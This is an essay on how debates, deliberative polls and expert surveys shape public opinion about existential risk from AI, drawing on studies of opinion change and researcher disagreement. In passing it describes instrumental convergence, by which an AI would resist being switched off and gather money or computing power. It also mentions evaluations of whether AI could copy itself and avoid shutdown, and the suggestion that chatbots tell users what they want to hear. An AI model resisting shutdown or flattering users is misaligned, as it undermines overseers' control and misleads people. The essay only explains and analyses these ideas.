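If the gap in concern becomes a party dispute, audiences will become harder to persuade and may start to treat applause as a signal from one side. In the West Texas study, viewers' responses to applause depended on which party they supported. A party dispute would also give commentators on rival channels a reason to tell their viewers that different sides had won the same AI debate, as they did with Clinton and Trump.

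## What happens when a random sample studies the question first

Most people who watch a debate hear the question argued once, without preparing. In a deliberative poll, a random sample reads about the question, discusses it in small groups and questions experts before answering it again. Researchers have tried to find out which of these stages changes people's minds.

### Reading, talking and questioning experts

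Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), point out that well before the event, people who accept an invitation begin to notice the subject and talk about it with friends and relatives, who mostly resemble them. During the weekend they also chat in corridors and over meals. An organiser who surveys them only at recruitment and at the end can't separate the effects of these conversations from those of the formal discussions.

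Goodin and Niemeyer tracked the attitudes of an Australian citizens' jury, a small panel that hears witnesses and then writes a joint report, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003). The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer conclude that private reflection may matter far more than supporters of public discussion assume.

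The jury was small, though, and "information" meant more than reading. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes how twelve randomly selected people from Far North Queensland spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest that protesters had tried to stop in the 1980s. They visited the road and questioned technical witnesses and local representatives. The information also came before the discussion, when the jurors had the most left to learn. If they had talked first and met the witnesses afterwards, the discussion might have changed their views more.

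In March 2002, Farrar and colleagues built an experiment that isolated the effect of the formal sessions into a deliberative poll for New Haven, Connecticut, and the towns around it. They interviewed 1,032 people by telephone, and 133 of them came for the weekend and received $200 each. The poll covered whether the local airport should expand its passenger service and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses.

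On Saturday morning half of the 16 small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport while the other half discussed taxes. Everyone then answered the survey again before the groups swapped topics. By then both halves had received the same invitation and reading and had the same chance to chat, so any difference in their views on the airport was probably due to the formal discussion.

J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* attributes most of the change in views on tax sharing to the formal sessions. Participants also became less keen on expanding the airport, but the formal sessions contributed less to that change. The airport was the more prominent issue, and people had probably heard many of the arguments already. But with fewer than 70 people in each half, a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation would have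 been hard to tell from chance. Each session also combined a small-group discussion with a panel of experts, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

AI risk partly resembles both issues. Many people have heard that some scientists fear extinction, but few have discussed why a capable system might hide its aims. If the New Haven pattern holds, formal discussion would change opinions about hidden aims more than opinions about extinction.

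The more recent *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared three ways of preparing for a group discussion, one of which used an AI to guide people's reflection. It reports that the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group narrowed during the discussion however people had prepared. The gap narrowed by 0.56 points after the AI-guided reflection and by 0.45 and 0.37 points after the other two. Opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three conditions.

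### Deliberative polls about AI

The deliberative polls on AI so far have dealt with more immediate questions than extinction. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, based on a Colorado law about algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The law doesn't cover generative AI or superintelligence. The lab recruited 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

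Groups of this size can reveal only large shifts. If opinion on a proposal is evenly split, the difference between the participants' and controls' final answers has a margin of error of about nine percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. A six-point change like the one at Harvard would be hard to detect in either sample.

In 2023, Meta and Stanford held the largest deliberative poll on generative AI, described in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and met by video in 166 small groups. Each country had its own control group. Participants considered how chatbots should behave, including whether the bots should seem human, remember past conversations or be available for romantic relationships.

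Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, reports that participants became more positive about AI, especially those who had been unfamiliar with it. The views of AI users and non-users also moved closer together. At Harvard, too, people who knew less changed more, but they became more worried. The two results are compatible, since someone can like chatbots and still fear superintelligence. They suggest that people unfamiliar with AI are more likely to change their views, and that the direction depends on what they hear. The Meta forum covered the design of a consumer product, whereas the Harvard audience heard about catastrophic risk.

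Another deliberative poll, on the use of AI in government, gave a similar result to Meta's. Participants considered whether AI should help officials place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. They became more supportive of using AI after learning about these cases. Both results count against the assumption that people will fear AI more as they learn about it.

Later forums have covered newer AI products. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that Meta held its third forum, on generative AI, in October 2024. In November 2025, according to Stanford FSI, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The same month, 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals, which appear in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*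 (2026).

Nobody appears to have held a deliberative poll on whether AI could cause human extinction. Kestin and Soares wrote in March 2026 that researchers had done comparatively little work on how audiences' beliefs about this risk change after structured discussion. Their own audience is the closest case, but it was self-selected and heard a single advocate.

### Who changes places with whom

The Meta forums produced enough data to study another kind of change, which does not show up in averages. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion. The table shows two possible outcomes.

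| Person | Before | After: everyone moves halfway to 5 | After: people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Brian | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ellen | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The average is 5 throughout, and both discussions end with the same five answers: 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. But in the first, everyone has become more moderate. In the second, Dev has gone from supporting the proposal to mildly opposing it, and Carla from neutral to its strongest supporter.

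Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling opinion mixing. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, written *τ*, which compares every possible pair of people:

*τ* = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. In the first discussion no pair swaps order, so *τ* is 1. In the second, four pairs swap (Asha with Brian, Asha with Dev, Carla with Dev, and Carla with Ellen) and six don't, so *τ* is (6 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.2. A lower *τ* means more mixing.

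Goyal and colleagues applied this to the 2023 forum and to an earlier one on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Both had control groups that only filled in the two surveys. Participants' opinions mixed more than the controls' did on 69 of 71 questions (97%) in the earlier forum and on 41 of 44 (93%) in the one on AI. The share of pairs that kept their order follows from *τ*:

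| Forum | Median *τ*, participants | Median *τ*, controls | Pairs keeping their order, participants | Pairs keeping their order, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worlds, 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 62% | 65% |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 66% | 69% |

Deliberation has a very consistent but small effect. In the control groups, which had no briefing, discussion or experts, about a third of pairs swapped places. Deliberation added only two or three swaps per hundred pairs. People's survey answers change a great deal on their own, so some of the gross change in any debate audience must be unrelated to the debate.

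The 97% is also weaker evidence than 69 independent results would be, because the same people answered all the questions. If participants were tired after hours of video calls and filled in the second survey carelessly, nearly every question would show more mixing. Goyal and colleagues think the mixing suggests that participants reconsidered their views, but random answers would also lower *τ*.

Careless answering is unlikely to be the main explanation, at least in the AI forum. Random answers tend to increase disagreement, but it fell on 40 of that forum's 44 questions. The median fall in variance, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was 9.3% among participants and 5.8% among controls. The evidence from the earlier forum is less clear, since disagreement rose on 28 of its 71 questions. The controls talked to nobody, yet their answers moved closer together in both forums. Some of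 the narrowing in the experiment on AI-guided reflection may therefore have come from people answering the same questions again.

### What people said in the groups

Goyal and colleagues studied a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities, to find out which features of a discussion accompany changes of opinion. The event's 617 participants discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. Language models rated 6,232 of their statements on whether they supported the proposal (0 for opposition, 1 for neutral, 2 for support), how well they justified it and how new the point was to the group.

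The support voiced in a group predicted how its members' opinions changed. In a group whose statements averaged 1.5 for support, where 1 was neutral, members' support for the proposal rose about 0.8 points more on a 0 to 10 scale than in a group that averaged 1. That difference would be about 1.0 points if the statements in both groups scored one point higher, out of five, for justification. Raising new points did not detectably change the difference.

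The model scored "justification" by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a misleading anecdote would score well. Like the Intelligence Squared analyses, the ratings don't show whether an argument was sound.

The evidence that justification matters more than novelty is also weaker than the summary suggests. The estimate for novelty had a wide margin of error, and if the two estimates are treated as independent, a gap this large between them would arise by chance about one time in ten. New points may matter less than well-supported ones, or the ratings may be too crude to show the effect of new points.

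These findings are observational, as Goyal and colleagues stress. Nobody assigned some groups to give reasons and others to withhold them, and this event had no control group. People may have come to support a proposal while reading the briefing and then spoken in favor of it, in which case their supportive statements would be a result of the opinion change, not its cause.

This problem is somewhat smaller for the participants who said nothing about a proposal, 28% on average. Their opinions also moved toward what others in their group had said, by about three-quarters as much as the opinions of those who spoke. They made none of the statements themselves, so listening seems to have had some effect. But a group may still have had something else in common, such as a likeable member whom everyone wanted to agree with. Researchers could resolve more of this uncertainty by asking randomly chosen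 groups to give an example for every claim.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

If balanced information causes most of the opinion change, people might change in similar ways without a group. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested this in *DeliberationBench* with 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the Meta forum on generative AI. Each participant talked to one of six language models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, the models were not told to persuade.

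Opinions on the 65 proposals tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. A match this close would arise by chance about one time in 100 for the proposals about chatbots and about one time in 50 for those about American politics. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot or answering twice can't explain the match.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the deliberative polls, but barely changed (+0.03) after the conversations with language models. Overall, opinions spread out slightly after those conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group.

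Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, while a neighbour with different politics won't, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that people in a group hear one another's views and adjust to them, as the experiment on AI-guided reflection suggests, while a person alone with a chatbot has no group to adjust to. Taken with the Australian jury, the results roughly fit a pattern in which information strongly influences the direction in which views change, and being in a group brings them closer together. Tax sharing in New Haven may be an exception, though the formal sessions there included experts as well as neighbours.

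Hewitt and colleagues go further and call the models' influence broadly desirable because it resembles what a fair process produces. That conclusion holds only if the polls are a good standard. A language model and a briefing booklet may both reflect the opinions of educated professionals, and would then agree even if those opinions were wrong. AI risk also creates a conflict of interest, since a company's chatbot would be explaining whether that company's products might kill everyone.

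### A year later

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, followed participants for longer than most debate studies do. In 2021 nearly 1,000 Americans discussed climate and energy policy online in 104 small groups, while almost 700 others only answered the surveys. A year later, around the 2022 midterm elections, the researchers examined whether people who had deliberated were more likely to vote according to their policy priorities.

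They had found a lasting effect once before, after more than 500 voters met in person at a national event in 2019. A year later, taking part had indirectly affected whom people intended to vote for in the presidential election. Deliberation had increased civic engagement, a combined measure of how involved people were in public affairs, and that engagement influenced their voting intentions.

Researchers estimate such an effect in two steps, measuring how much the event raised engagement and then how much engagement changed votes. Random assignment can prevent bias in the first step, but the researchers don't randomly assign engagement itself. People whose interest grew most may have differed in other ways that also affected their vote, in which case the second step would overstate the effect of engagement.

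A participant could also forget every argument about solar power, return to her old view of it, and still vote differently a year later because the weekend got her reading the news. If deliberation on AI risk had a similar effect, participants' estimates of the chance of extinction might return to their earlier levels while the subject stayed on their minds. That would reverse the short-term pattern in some of the message tests, where estimates rose more readily than the priority people gave the issue.

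Petty and Cacioppo's theory gives some reason to expect that opinions formed in a deliberative poll will last longer than those formed in a nine-minute chat, whose effect had shrunk by more than half after a month. Researchers could test this for AI risk by asking participants and controls to estimate the same probability again after six months.

### Briefings, budgets and group pressure

Someone has to choose what participants read and which experts they meet. Even when advisers from rival camps check the material, they decide which disagreements count, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this from "a view from nowhere". The choice would matter a great deal on AI risk, because a briefing that opened with deepfakes and lost jobs would leave less room for the argument about superintelligence, while starting with Hinton's warnings would make everything else look minor.

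Organisers could measure this problem by having each camp write its own fair-minded briefing and randomly assigning each version to half of the groups. The difference between the two halves' final views would show how much of the result came from the briefing, and if it were small, critics would have little left to object to.

Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. VLGA's *Citizen Juries an overview* gives a budget of A$89,000 for a jury in the Australian city of Greater Bendigo and about A$180,000 for a larger panel in Melbourne. Online events avoid travel and hotel costs, and Stanford's platform replaces human moderators with software that limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts quiet members to speak and asks the group when it is ready to move on. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a review of the evidence on such systems, reports that participants on the Stanford platform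 rated discussions as highly with an automated moderator as with a human one on several measures.

Software can't yet replace the participants, though it would be cheaper still. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 poll in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens, built from real participants' survey records, didn't match the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. They were not reliably closer to the real panel when they debated one another than when each reasoned alone.

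Critics also worry that people in a group give in to one another. *Deliberative Distortions?* lists three possible forms: homogenisation, in which members come to sound alike; polarisation, in which a group moves further in the direction it already leaned; and domination by the most confident or privileged members. Random assignment should make polarisation less likely, because it mixes people who disagree. But Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, which split roughly evenly between those that found more polarisation after deliberation and those that found less.

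Participants in an AI-mediated process run by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But the process limited direct contact between participants, and people don't always notice pressure. Deliberative polls have a better safeguard, because members answer the final survey individually and, unlike members of a citizens' jury, don't need to agree on anything. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) also presents a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applies it to a large randomised experiment.

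The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a different objection. If participants change their minds a great deal, many people who didn't take part will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the result shows what the public would think under good conditions, and that news coverage can pass on the reasons behind it. They would prefer to have far more people deliberate, and they hope automated moderation will make that affordable. Until then, a deliberative poll that left participants calmer or more frightened about AI would not show what the wider public currently believes.

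### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed giving deliberating citizens influence over AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) starts by explaining why the AI race continued even though Dario Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models that month, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Each company, and each of the governments in Washington and Beijing, fears that if it slows down, a rival will take advantage.

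Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a hare the stag escapes. Made-up values show how the choice works for a company with one rival:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, the company should slow down when

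4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is more than two-thirds. Nobody has to force the company. It needs only enough confidence in its rival, and Landemore and Tang think that requires inspection and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators can inspect the models, but the companies engage them and define the limits they test against, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

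The comparison works only if the players value a shared slowdown more than a lead. If the 3 in the table were a 5, the company would do better by racing whatever its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance won't solve. An executive who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely may well see the lead as worth a 5, so the plan depends partly on beliefs about the likelihood of catastrophe, which experts dispute. It also isn't obvious that Beijing or Washington would trust an assembly more than an inspector.

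Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens are well placed to say how much risk society should bear, set limits on emergency powers in advance and judge afterwards whether institutions behaved properly, but poorly placed to diagnose a technical failure, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Setting the pace of AI involves both kinds of question. Citizens could decide that a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe is too high, but they would still depend on experts to tell them whether a new model poses that much risk.

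Members choosing between several speeds might also fail to produce a stable majority. Suppose a third of them prefer a halt to a slowdown and a slowdown to full speed. Another third prefer a slowdown to full speed and full speed to a halt. The rest prefer full speed to a halt and a halt to a slowdown, which they think has all the drawbacks of a halt without the safety. Two-thirds then prefer a halt to a slowdown, two-thirds prefer a slowdown to full speed, and two-thirds prefer full speed to a halt, so the outcome depends on the order in which the pairs are put to a vote.

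Discussion may make such deadlocks rarer. Farrar and colleagues report that participants in earlier deliberative polls generally came closer to judging the options on a single scale, such as slowest to fastest, with each person liking an option less the further it is from their favourite. If everyone ranked the options this way, the cycle could not occur.

An assembly of this kind could also provide the missing evidence on beliefs about extinction risk. Its organisers could ask members for a probability of catastrophe when they are recruited, after the briefing, after the discussions and a year later, and ask the same questions of people who were drawn at random but not invited.

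## How a debate presents expert disagreement to the public

In Toronto, two eminent scientists argued that AI was an existential threat and two argued that it was not. A listener who knew nothing else about the field might have concluded that AI researchers are evenly divided. Surveys of researchers give a more complicated picture, which a two-sided debate cannot convey well.

### What AI researchers think

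*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey, a 2023 poll of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey included several versions of a question about extinction. The 1,321 people who answered the version that Kestin and Soares later adapted for Harvard gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

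In the journal version of the survey, Grace and Sandkühler report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Even among researchers who expected more bad than good from AI, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good outcomes.

These answers are now three years old. The same team repeated the survey in 2024, and *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) gives some of the results. Of 1,580 researchers, over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research higher priority. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is a party to the dispute, since he co-wrote a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. He thinks the figures would be higher today. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI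 researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

A survey from University College London seems to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The survey also found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll.

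Both sets of results can be true, because a researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. A separate category for "alignment and control" took in another 4%, so someone who wrote that they feared losing control of AI might not appear under existential risk. The sample is also weak, because the final 4,260 are only about 4% of the 99,516 people the team emailed, and the views of the rest are unknown.

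O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. In their view, this treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. The survey's lead author replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The objection to probabilities has some force, because a researcher who designs image classifiers has no obvious way of calculating the chance of extinction. But asking people to name their greatest worry can't replace asking for probabilities, since it doesn't reveal what they think of other dangers.

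### Four chairs

A fair division of seats between the two sides of a debate depends on the motion. If ten researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 38% and 80%, their median estimate would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, as in the 2023 survey. Nine of them would support a motion that the risk is at least 1%, four would support one that it is at least 10%, and only one would support one that it is above 50%.

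Even when the speakers are divided in the same proportion as experts, the division shows only what share of experts fall on each side of the motion, not how far apart their estimates are. Suppose the motion is that the risk exceeds 5%. Two speakers on each side would correctly represent researchers if half said 4% and half said 6%, which is close to agreement. They would also do so if half said 0% and half said 100%, which is as far apart as estimates can be.

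Four speakers could match the survey's median and mean almost exactly if their estimates were 0%, 5%, 5% and 55%. But the two in the middle would have nothing to argue about, and organisers such as Donvan look for speakers with well-known opposing views. Organisers of a deliberative poll have more freedom because their panels don't need two sides.

The experts whom audiences have heard of are also unusual. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 11 well-known figures, taking them from secondary sources. The estimates range from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and all but LeCun give at least 10%. The share giving at least 10% is about twice that among researchers in the surveys, probably because people rarely become famous for giving a low estimate such as 2%.

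A listener who trusts both sides equally may split the difference between their estimates, but she can do this in more than one way. The list gives Bengio's estimate as 20%. If she takes LeCun's as 0.01%, the ordinary average is 10%. She could instead convert the estimates to odds, 1 to 4 for Bengio and about 1 to 10,000 for LeCun, and take the geometric mean, which is about 1 to 200, or 0.5%. If Yudkowsky, at 95%, replaced Bengio, the same two methods would give 48% and 4%. Her conclusion would depend on her method and on whom the organisers had invited, and not on the opinions of researchers as a whole.

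### Tools and agents

Experts also disagree about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent. Severin Field surveyed 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that humans can control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and they expect it to develop drives to preserve itself.

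The clusters are looser than they sound. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation reached 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, so many people hold some beliefs from each cluster. About 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (Field's summary gives 78%), and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. That is a sensible position, but neither side of a debate represents it.

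Mixed feelings may even be the most common ones. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. The share among the public was 21%.

One idea that separates the clusters is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a system trying to cure a disease and a system trying to win at chess would both fail if somebody switched them off, so each has a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. Similar reasoning applies to getting money or computing power. Much of Soares and Yudkowsky's case depends on this theory, because it would explain how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to conflict with people.

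Only 21% of Field's experts knew the term well or fairly well. The paper's summary describes them as the experts who "had heard of" it, which understates how many had, since others knew a little about it or had come across the name. Still, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The experts who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from real disagreement.

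Knowing the term may make people less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about how it might go wrong. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, where knowing such terms is part of the job.

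Field also gave each expert one of four short texts to read, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on opinion, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that sceptical experts will change their minds once somebody explains the danger to them.

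### Who can complain of false balance?

False balance means giving two positions equal coverage when expert support for them is unequal, which makes experts look evenly divided. The usual example is climate change, where broadcasters used to pair a climate scientist with someone who denied that humans were warming the planet, though nearly all climate scientists accept that they are.

In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. The economists were almost unanimous about some claims and divided about others. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing the claims that most economists agreed on from the ones that divided them, even though they had seen the same numbers.

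Showing the audience a chart of survey results before the speeches might help correct the impression a debate gives of expert opinion, but it may not be enough. Koehler's participants had the figures too, and reading two short comments still left them with a less clear sense of what the figures showed. Four people arguing for an hour and a half should be harder to set aside than two comments.

Judging whether a debate on AI risk is falsely balanced, though, requires knowing how expert opinion is divided. The table uses five questions from the surveys by Field, by O'Donovan and colleagues, and by the team whose 2024 results Alexander reports. It shows how many of four speakers would come from the worried side if organisers assigned places in proportion to the responses.

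| What puts a researcher on the worried side | Share of researchers | Worried speakers out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3 |
| Wanting higher priority for safety research | 72% | 3 |
| Giving extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance | Over half | At least 2 |
| Thinking that AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 0 |
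| Naming existential risk as the greatest worry | 3% | 0 |

A sceptic can cite the last row of the table to complain that a view held by 3% of researchers gets half the debate. Bengio's supporters can answer that most researchers want more work on safety, and that it is LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% that gets too much time. Each complaint is based on a survey of AI researchers. The choice of survey question matters much less on climate change, because scientists agree so widely that humans are causing the warming.

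The two sides can also disagree about who counts as an expert. Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. AI safety researchers averaged 1.6, and people working in industry averaged 3.6. The groups were small, with about ten safety researchers and 18 industry workers, but the gap is very large. Safety researchers have spent the most time on the question, though many chose the field because they were already worried. Engineers know the systems best, but they work for the companies that sell them. An organiser would have trouble finding even four speakers with no reason to lean one way.

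Signature counts don't show how divided experts are. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, has 1,171 signatories who work for leading AI companies. They say there is a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and they ask the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow development. That is a striking number of insiders, but a petition doesn't record how many of their colleagues read it and disagreed, and this one doesn't put a number on the risk.

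### After weeks of argument

Experts may disagree so much about AI risk because they haven't listened to each other properly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes 22 participants, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

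A group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics spent weeks studying and answering each other's arguments. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The concerned group's final median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. Even the five-point fall may not mean much, because one or two people changing their minds can shift the median of a group of 11.

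The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap. They were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Severe harm was defined broadly and included large falls in population or well-being. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

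The Harvard audience changed its views more than the forecasters did, and in about an hour, though its self-described experts responded more like the forecasters. A large shift at a public event suggests that many listeners hadn't heard the case before. It is poor evidence about which side is right, because people who know both cases well can argue for weeks without changing their minds.

An evening's debate could show listeners what each expert believes and what further question divides them, but it is unlikely to settle a disagreement that weeks of patient work did not.

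### What the Toronto speakers disagreed about

The Toronto debate presented expert disagreement rather badly because the speakers were often answering different questions. LeCun thought there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem as they built the systems. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit there was a risk so that somebody would solve it. Suppose all three had believed that the chance of catastrophe was 20% if nobody made a special effort and 1% if many people did. LeCun could have quoted the 1% and Bengio the 20%, and the audience would have heard a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, even though the speakers differed only about how much effort to expect.

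LeCun also believed he knew, in outline, how to design an AI as capable as a person that would remain obedient. Whether such a design would work is a technical question, and probably the most important one on which he and the worried side disagreed. Few listeners could have judged it, and a six-minute speech leaves little time to explain it.

The debaters spent much of the evening on how soon advanced AI would arrive, though the motion gave no date. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be five to 20 years away, partly because of the progress of language models. LeCun thought language models had fundamental limits, but that another approach, such as his own, might lead to human-level AI in about the same time. Mitchell thought LeCun's approach would fail too. A listener who heard LeCun criticise language models could easily have felt reassured without noticing that his forecast was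 nearly as short as Tegmark's.

The speakers also kept moving from whether the risk was real to the separate question of what governments should do about it. Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation and bias. Even if it does, that is a reason to drop the subject only if the risk of extinction is tiny, which was the point in dispute.

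Nobody seems to have tested whether the audience could describe the experts' positions after a debate. Organisers could test this with a couple of questions on the second ballot, such as whether LeCun expects human-level AI within 20 years. They could also ask every speaker beforehand for two probabilities of catastrophe by a fixed date, one assuming companies carry on as they are and one assuming governments step in. If they shared the answers before the first speech, the audience would know which disagreements were real.

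### Whether to turn up

An expert invited to debate may worry that accepting will make a bad argument look respectable. For *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019), Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch ran six experiments, mostly on vaccination, in which people met a science denier's arguments with or without a reply from someone defending the science. Leaving the denier unanswered did the most damage to people's attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated. Correcting the facts helped, and so did exposing the denier's techniques, such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe. Doing both was no better than doing one. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired, even among the listeners they thought most likely to resist.

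Researchers who study debates about settled science know in advance which speaker is wrong. In a debate on AI risk, each side could claim to be defending science and call the other side deniers. A sceptic might accuse Yoshua Bengio of scaremongering, Bengio might accuse the sceptic of demanding impossible proof, and listeners would have no agreed body of evidence to check either charge against.

The effect of refusing also depends on whether the event can go ahead without the expert. In the experiments the denier spoke anyway, so the audience heard only the denier when nobody answered. If an expert's refusal cancels a debate, the audience hears neither side that evening. An expert deciding whether to accept should therefore find out whether the organisers have a replacement, and how good that person is.

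In September 2026 Alexander challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and long-standing sceptic about AI catastrophe, to debate him "anywhere, anytime". Alexander felt that Pinker had been calling people like him paranoid for long enough and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complex issue to two options and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who seems dominant and who comes to watch. He added that rationalists should bet on predictions that people can check, not on who will persuade an audience.

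Pinker had done only one such debate, with the science writer Matt Ridley, against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had found the debate edifying.

Evidence from other debates supports his point about audience selection, and the range of researchers' estimates supports his point about the two options. His criticism of debates over put-downs may be too harsh, since people who judged Intelligence Squared transcripts without knowing the results found more strong arguments on the winning side.

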